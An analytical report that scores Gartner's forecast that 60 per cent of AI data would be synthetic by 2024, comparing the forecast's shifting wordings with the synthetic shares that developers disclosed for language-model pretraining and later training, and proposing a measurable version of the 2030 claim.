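The most repeated forecast about synthetic data is a 2021 projection by the research and consulting firm Gartner that 60 per cent of the data used for AI and analytics projects would be synthetic by 2024. The forecast has no single score because the measured figure for 2024 ranges from under 1 per cent to 98 per cent, depending on what the 60 per cent is a share of.

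### Where the 60 per cent came from

A post on Gartner's blog dated 24 July 2021 predicts that by 2024 synthetic data will make up 60 per cent of the data used for "the development of AI and analytics projects". A Wall Street Journal article had attributed the forecast to Gartner the day before. *Are You Still Using Real Data to Train Your AI?* (Strickland, 2022) links to the post, whose web address states the forecast. INFORMS (2022), the professional society for operations research, repeated the wording in March 2022.

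Gartner also expected synthetic data to halve the amount of real data that machine learning needs, according to Aetion's *Predictions and resolutions for synthetic data* (2021), a post on a vendor's blog. Together the two predictions imply how much real data a synthetic record can replace. Suppose a project that would once have needed 100 real records now needs 50. If 60 per cent of its data is synthetic, it uses 75 synthetic records to replace the other 50 real ones, so each synthetic record is worth two thirds of a real one. Gartner may not have intended the two figures to be combined, but they are not absurd for a single project.

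In a press release of August 2023, Gartner (2023) predicted that 60 per cent of "data for AI" would be synthetic by 2024, up from 1 per cent in 2021. Gartner did not explain in the release how it arrived at either number.

A rise from 1 to 60 per cent in three years would have meant going from 1 synthetic item for every 99 real ones in 2021 to about 150 for every 100 in 2024. If the amount of real data had stayed the same, synthetic data would have had to grow about 150-fold. The datasets of language models were growing 2.4-fold a year, so their synthetic data would have had to grow about 2,000-fold.

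Later versions changed what the percentage referred to. Tech Brew's *A primer on synthetic data which is gaining steam for AI* (2022) said that 60 per cent of "all AI training data" "may be" synthetic. After the 2023 press release, Tech Monitor reported that the share would be more than 60 per cent and moved the date to the end of 2024. Rockel (2024), in *Synthetic data to train machine learning models may be key*, applied the percentage to the data used to train AI models and gave the date as "by this year".

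Training data is only part of the data used to develop AI and analytics projects. Companies also use synthetic records to test software, demonstrate products and analyse customers without exposing their names. The 2021 wording could cover these uses, although they don't involve training data.

In September 2025, after the forecast's deadline had passed, AI Magazine (2025) still reported that Gartner "predicts" a 60 per cent share by 2024. The consultancy Cogent Infotech mentioned estimates that over 60 per cent of the data used in AI applications in 2024 had been synthetic or augmented, but it named no measurement. That figure is probably the old forecast restated in the past tense. A scorer could easily mistake it for the outcome and mark the forecast correct without independent evidence.

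### The claims about 2026 and 2030

Gartner's bolder estimate was that by 2030 synthetic data would "completely overshadow real data in AI models". It appeared in *Is Synthetic Data the Future of AI?* (2022), an interview with the Gartner analyst Alexander Linden. About ten weeks later, a Gartner vice-president wrote in AI Business (2022) that synthetic data would overshadow real data "in a wide range of AI models". This version drops "completely" and allows real data to remain dominant in some fields. A blog post by the chipmaker Nvidia, which sells tools for making synthetic data, reports a third version, in which most of the data used in AI will be artificial by 2030.

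The three versions could easily receive different grades. A synthetic share of 55 per cent would be enough for the version that says "most" but not for the one that says "completely overshadow". The grade for the version about a wide range of models would depend on how many kinds of model someone checked.

The report that Nvidia's post quotes dates from June 2021 and belongs to Gartner's Maverick Research series, in which analysts argue for provocative ideas outside the firm's usual process for reaching a consensus. That label makes the 2030 claim look more like a thought experiment than an official forecast, but readers of the press coverage had no way to know about it. Gartner repeated the claim in 2022 without the label.

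Press articles also credit Gartner with projecting that synthetic data will make up 75 per cent of AI data in 2026 and all of it by 2030. The 2026 figure probably began as a prediction about the share of businesses making synthetic data. SAS's *Why Synthetic Data Is Essential for Your Organization's AI-Driven Future* (2024) cites a Gartner report of 28 February 2024 for the prediction that 75 per cent of businesses will use generative AI to make synthetic customer data by 2026, up from under 5 per cent in 2023. RTInsights' *Three Bold Predictions for the Future of Generative AI (GenAI)* gives the same figures. Dataversity's *When Real Data Runs Dry*, however, attributes to Gartner the prediction that 75 per cent of the data used in AI projects will be synthetic by 2026.

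The number and the year match, but a share of businesses has become a share of data. If three quarters of companies each made one small synthetic table, the claim about businesses would be true even though almost no data was synthetic. "100 per cent by 2030" looks like a rounding-up of "completely overshadow". Both explanations are inferences, and Gartner could have published the 75 per cent share of data in a report for paying clients. Until someone produces such a report, a scorer shouldn't count the press version against Gartner.

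The prediction about businesses comes due this year, and a representative survey could settle it. Gartner no longer displays it prominently. *3 Bold and Actionable Predictions for the Future of GenAI* (2025) keeps the prediction about specialised models that previously appeared alongside it, but the other two predictions are now about AI agents and models that handle several kinds of media.

### Other firms, and Gartner's silence on the result

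No other firm appears to have published an independent projection of the synthetic share. Arthur D. Little's *Synthetic data* repeats Gartner's figure of 60 per cent. Forrester, a competitor of Gartner, named synthetic data one of five important advances in AI, according to Aetion, but did not project its share.

According to Tech Brew, the AI analytics firm Cognilytica valued the synthetic data market at $110 million in 2021, based on 76 companies, and projected that it would reach $1.15 billion by 2027. That is growth of 48 per cent a year, which would make the market 3.2 times as large in 2024 as in 2021. Gartner projected that synthetic data's share would grow 60-fold over the same three years. Both forecasts could be right, because companies can make their own synthetic data and the cost per item can fall. But sales would then be a very poor guide to the share, so rapid market growth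 would be little evidence of whether Gartner's 60 per cent forecast came true.

One of Gartner's own analysts sounded less sure about synthetic data than the firm's 60 per cent forecast implied. *Why synthetic data is such a hot topic* (Vanian, 2021) quotes Sumit Agarwal, who said in December 2021, two to three years before the forecast's deadline, that synthetic-data start-ups needed several more years to improve their technology and prove it beyond a few test cases. The article also quotes Duke Energy's chief information officer, who said that the company's experiments with synthetic data had produced AI systems that weren't very good.

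Gartner has not published an easily found account of how the forecast turned out. In June of the deadline year, it released an interview, *Safeguarding Privacy with Synthetic Data* (2024), in which the analyst Alys Woodward explained what was holding back widespread adoption. She said many people assume that synthetic data must be inferior because it isn't real. The interview doesn't mention the 60 per cent figure. Slow adoption wouldn't refute that figure, since a few heavy users could generate most of the world's training data, but discussing it at length would be odd if synthetic data were already the majority almost everywhere.

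A year later, Gartner (2025) predicted that 60 per cent of data and analytics leaders would face "critical failures" in managing synthetic data by 2027. This figure could be confused with the identical one in the old forecast, but it is a share of people rather than of data. The new prediction will be hard to score unless Gartner defines a critical failure.

### Share of what?

To calculate a share, a scorer needs a rule for what counts as synthetic, a population of data and a unit of measurement. Gartner has not publicly specified any of the three.

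Gartner's definition of synthetic data was broad in 2021. Network Computing quotes Gartner as including data generated "by applying a sampling technique to real-world data" and data from simulations. Linden described augmentation and anonymisation as further types of data synthesis, but according to Nvidia's post, developers don't usually count augmented or anonymised data as synthetic. Augmentation means making altered copies of real examples, such as rotated or brightened photographs, and has been routine in image recognition for more than a decade. If a developer has a million photographs and makes five altered copies of each, the synthetic share is 5/6, or 83 per cent, under the broad definition and zero under the narrow one.

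Rewritten text raises a similar problem. This report counts human text rewritten by a model as synthetic, but counting it as human is defensible if the question is whether AI can do without human knowledge. For some datasets, that would reduce the synthetic share to almost zero.

Developers also collect machine-written text from the web unintentionally. Gartner (2026) warned that nearly all the usual sources of training data will eventually contain some, but a source that does can still be overwhelmingly human-written. The marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector over 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl and estimated in 2025 that about half of new articles were machine-written. Detectors make mistakes, and articles are only one kind of page. But if half of all new pages were machine-written and new pages add about 4 per cent a year to the indexed web, unintended synthetic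 text would grow by only about 2 per cent of the web each year. That is too little to bring the share for 2024 up to 60 per cent.

The unit of measurement matters just as much. A company might have two AI projects, one that trains a driving system on 2,000 gigabytes of simulated video and one that predicts customer behaviour from 10 gigabytes of real records. Its data would be 99.5 per cent synthetic by volume and 50 per cent synthetic by number of projects. In a survey of the share of companies that use synthetic data, it would count the same as a firm that had made a single synthetic test table.

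According to The Hindu, Gartner also expected generative AI to account for 10 per cent of all data produced by 2025. This is compatible with the figure of 60 per cent for AI data, because training sets are a small part of everything that cameras, phones and machines record.

### What developers report

Developers of language models have published the best measurements of the synthetic share. The original forecast was probably more about simulated images and banking tables than text, since it predates ChatGPT by over a year. But nobody publishes comparable totals for images or tables, and the later wordings about "all AI training data" clearly include language models.

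Microsoft's technical report on Phi-4, a model released in December 2024, gives an unusually full breakdown of the model's training data. Phi-4 processed about 10 trillion tokens in pretraining.

| Phi-4's pretraining data | Share of tokens processed | Distinct tokens (billions) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 15% | 1,300 | 1.2 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic text | 40% | 290 | 13.8 |
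| Code | 20% | 820 | 2.4 |
| Books, papers and similar sources | 10% | 580 | 1.7 |

The table supports four estimates of the synthetic share of Phi-4's data. Synthetic data made up 40 per cent of the tokens processed, or 55 per cent counting the rewritten pages. It made up only 9 per cent of the distinct tokens, or 18 per cent counting the rewritten pages. The shares of distinct tokens are lower because Microsoft repeated the synthetic text almost 14 times and the web pages hardly at all. All four figures are slightly too low because the code category also includes some synthetic code.

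Most large models of 2024 were trained on a far smaller share of synthetic data. DeepSeek has said that it pretrained DeepSeek-V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic text, although some of the pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. Meta's paper on Llama 3 describes no synthetic text in pretraining. Alibaba used some synthetic text for Qwen2.5 but did not say how much.

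The share seems to have risen since then. The next table lists the models and datasets whose developers have disclosed enough to calculate the share or at least put bounds on it.

| Model or dataset | Date | Stage | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Pretraining | None added on purpose |
| Nemotron-CC (Nvidia's public web dataset) | December 2024 | Pretraining | 1.9 of 6.3 trillion tokens, 30% |
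| Phi-4 | December 2024 | Pretraining | 55% of tokens processed |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Pretraining | "Trillions" of 36 trillion, at least 6% |
| Solar Open (Upstage) | January 2026 | Pretraining | 4.5 of about 20 trillion, 23% |
| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | January 2026 | Pretraining | Over 8 trillion for a 17-trillion-token run, about 47% |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | June 2024 | Later training | Over 98% |
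| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | July 2024 | Later training | "Vast majority" of fine-tuning examples |

The synthetic shares for Nemotron-CC and Trinity Large count mainly rephrased or reworked human text, so both would fall to nearly zero under a rule that excluded rewriting. For Qwen3, Alibaba separately counts the text that its models extracted from documents and cleaned up, but a strict grader might add it to the synthetic total.

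Other reports give no usable figure for the share of synthetic data. The Kimi K2 team rephrased articles and mathematical texts, each collection at most twice, but did not publish a total for synthetic data. Nvidia did not publish one for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not publish one for their leading models.

The rise in the table may partly reflect which developers choose to report. Those that generated trillions of synthetic tokens have more reason to publish their synthetic share than those that used only filtered web pages. The table is therefore better evidence that very high synthetic shares have become possible in pretraining than that they have become normal.

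The synthetic share is higher in later stages of training. Nvidia used about 20,000 examples from human annotators to train Nemotron-4 340B to follow instructions, and models wrote the rest. Reasoning training raised the share further in 2025. The estimate that Epoch AI cites for DeepSeek's R1 implies a synthetic share of more than 99.9 per cent. This figure could also change depending on what counts as data, because some people would call a model's own attempts in reinforcement learning part of the training process instead.

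Surveys of companies measure how many businesses use synthetic data or are interested in it, rather than the share of data that is synthetic. Dataversity cites Forrester as saying that a majority of global businesses are working on initiatives that involve synthetic data. SAS reports Gartner's baseline that fewer than 5 per cent of businesses used generative AI to create synthetic customer data in 2023. Both can be true, since an initiative may be a pilot project and may not involve customer data or generative AI. SAS also cites a survey in which at least three quarters of respondents showed strong interest in synthetic data, but that doesn't mean they were using it to train models.

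### The scores

The pretraining score uses the four models from 2024 with known totals: Llama 3 (15 trillion tokens), Qwen2.5 (18 trillion), DeepSeek-V3 (15 trillion) and Phi-4 (10 trillion). Together they processed 58 trillion tokens. Phi-4 contributed 4 trillion synthetic tokens, or 5.5 trillion if rewritten pages count as synthetic. The synthetic share is 4/58, or 7 per cent, if rewritten pages are excluded and Qwen2.5 used no synthetic text. Including rewritten pages and assuming, generously to the forecast, that a fifth of Qwen2.5's data was synthetic raises the share to 9.1/58, or 16 per cent.

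When only distinct tokens are counted, the same method gives a synthetic share of 0.6 to 8 per cent for the four models. Phi-4 then adds only 3.3 trillion tokens to the total, of which 0.29 trillion to 0.58 trillion are synthetic.

The last column of the table gives the score of a baseline forecaster who accepted Gartner's figure of 1 per cent for 2021 and predicted no change.

| Share of what, in 2024 | Measured share | Error of the 60% forecast (percentage points) | Forecast divided by measured share | Error of "no change" (percentage points) |
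|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed in pretraining | 7–16% | 44–53 too high | 3.8–8.7 | 6–15 |
| Distinct tokens in pretraining | 0.6–8% | 52–59 too high | 7 to about 100 | 0–7 |
| Examples in later training | 98% | 38 too low | 0.6 | 97 |
| Companies using synthetic data | No comparable survey | No score | No score | No score |
| All data in AI and analytics projects | Never measured | No score | No score | No score |

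Gartner's forecast of 60 per cent was much too high for pretraining, where predicting no change would have been far more accurate. It was too low for later training, but predicting no change would have been much further off. The two errors are similar in percentage points, but the second looks trivial as a ratio, because a forecast of 60 per cent can be too low by a factor of at most 1.7. Comparing the shares of real data corrects this: Gartner's figure implies a share of 40 per cent, and the share in Nemotron-4's later training was 2 per cent, a twentieth of that.

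Counting secret datasets would probably not make the forecast correct for pretraining. If closed developers processed another 100 trillion tokens in 2024, about 86 per cent of those tokens would have had to be synthetic for the overall share to reach 60 per cent, and that assumes the count for the four open models that most favours the forecast. No large developer has reported a share close to that, even in 2026.

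The score for later training is based on weaker evidence. Nvidia designed Nemotron-4 340B partly to show what synthetic data could do, so its 98 per cent is probably near the top of the range for 2024. Meta also reported a high share, but described it only as the "vast majority". Any share above 60 per cent would still make the forecast too low, but the error could be much smaller than 38 points.

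Scoring the forecast against a single model can produce almost any verdict, depending on the model. The forecast is within 5 points of the truth if scored against Phi-4, but off by the full 60 if scored against DeepSeek-V3, which was released the same month. The last row of the table matters most for judging Gartner fairly, because it contains the wording the firm first published. Nobody can say whether the forecast was right on that wording, and Gartner would have had to define and collect the data itself to find out.

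### A version of the 2030 claim that could be scored

A usable question would fix the population, the stage and the unit, and would turn "completely overshadow" into a number. One version is:

*Among the ten language models released in 2030 with the most training compute whose developers disclose the make-up of their pretraining data, will the median synthetic share of tokens processed in pretraining be at least 90 per cent?*

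Text that a model wrote or rewrote would count as synthetic, and each repeated pass over it would count again. Machine-written pages from an ordinary web crawl would not count. The question would be void if fewer than five developers disclosed their share of synthetic data. A threshold of 50 per cent would test the version that Nvidia reports, in which "most" data is artificial. Testing the version about "a wide range of AI models" would mean listing the fields in advance, for example language, driving, medical imaging and fraud detection, and requiring a synthetic majority in at least three of the four.

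Later stages of training should have a separate question or none. The answer for those stages was already Yes by 2024, so including them could make the 2030 claim true because of something that had already happened.

In a simple model, the largest datasets now consist entirely of human text, the human part stops growing, and developers fill all further growth with synthetic text. The synthetic share reaches the 90 per cent threshold when the dataset is ten times its present size. That takes 2.6 years at 2.4-fold annual growth, which is well before 2030, and 6.6 years at 1.42-fold annual growth, the rate of the largest disclosed dataset. Reaching the 50 per cent threshold takes less than 10 months at the faster rate and about two years at the slower one.

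Developers would have to want such mixtures, though. The best mixture in the experiments by Kang and colleagues was only about 30 per cent synthetic, but at least one developer, Arcee, has gone further, to 47 per cent. Roughly an even chance seems reasonable for the 50 per cent version of the question, and a 10 per cent chance for the 90 per cent version. Both probabilities are judgements, and developers may come to disclose their mixtures so rarely that neither question can be resolved.

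### Is it enough to be right about the direction?

In its 2025 release, Gartner calls its predictions "strategic assumptions" and recommends them for planning over the next two to three years. A defender could argue that such figures should not be read as measurements, and that the forecast of 60 per cent by 2024 meant that synthetic data was about to become important and companies should prepare for it.

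Analysts correctly projected that the share of synthetic data would grow. Synthetic text was rarely used in language-model pretraining in 2021, but by early 2026 some developers were using trillions of tokens of it. In later stages of training, almost all the data became synthetic. This growth was not obvious in 2021, when investors and corporate users whom Vanian interviewed had serious doubts, as did a Gartner analyst. Telling clients to take synthetic data seriously was better advice than telling them to ignore it.

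But predicting that the share would rise from 1 per cent took little risk, because it had almost no room to fall. Projections of 5, 20 and 60 per cent would all have been right about the direction, so being right about it does not justify Gartner's choice of 60. Those projections would also have led a company to quite different budgets. A data manager who believed the 60 per cent figure might have cut spending on collecting and labelling real data in 2022, two years before even the large model with the highest share of synthetic pretraining data came close to 60 per cent.

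Gartner's 60 per cent forecast deserves partial credit, because the share of synthetic data did rise sharply, but the figure was several times too high for the pretraining of language models. Gartner published neither a method nor a result, so the forecast is weak evidence about its 2030 claim, which is even less precisely worded.
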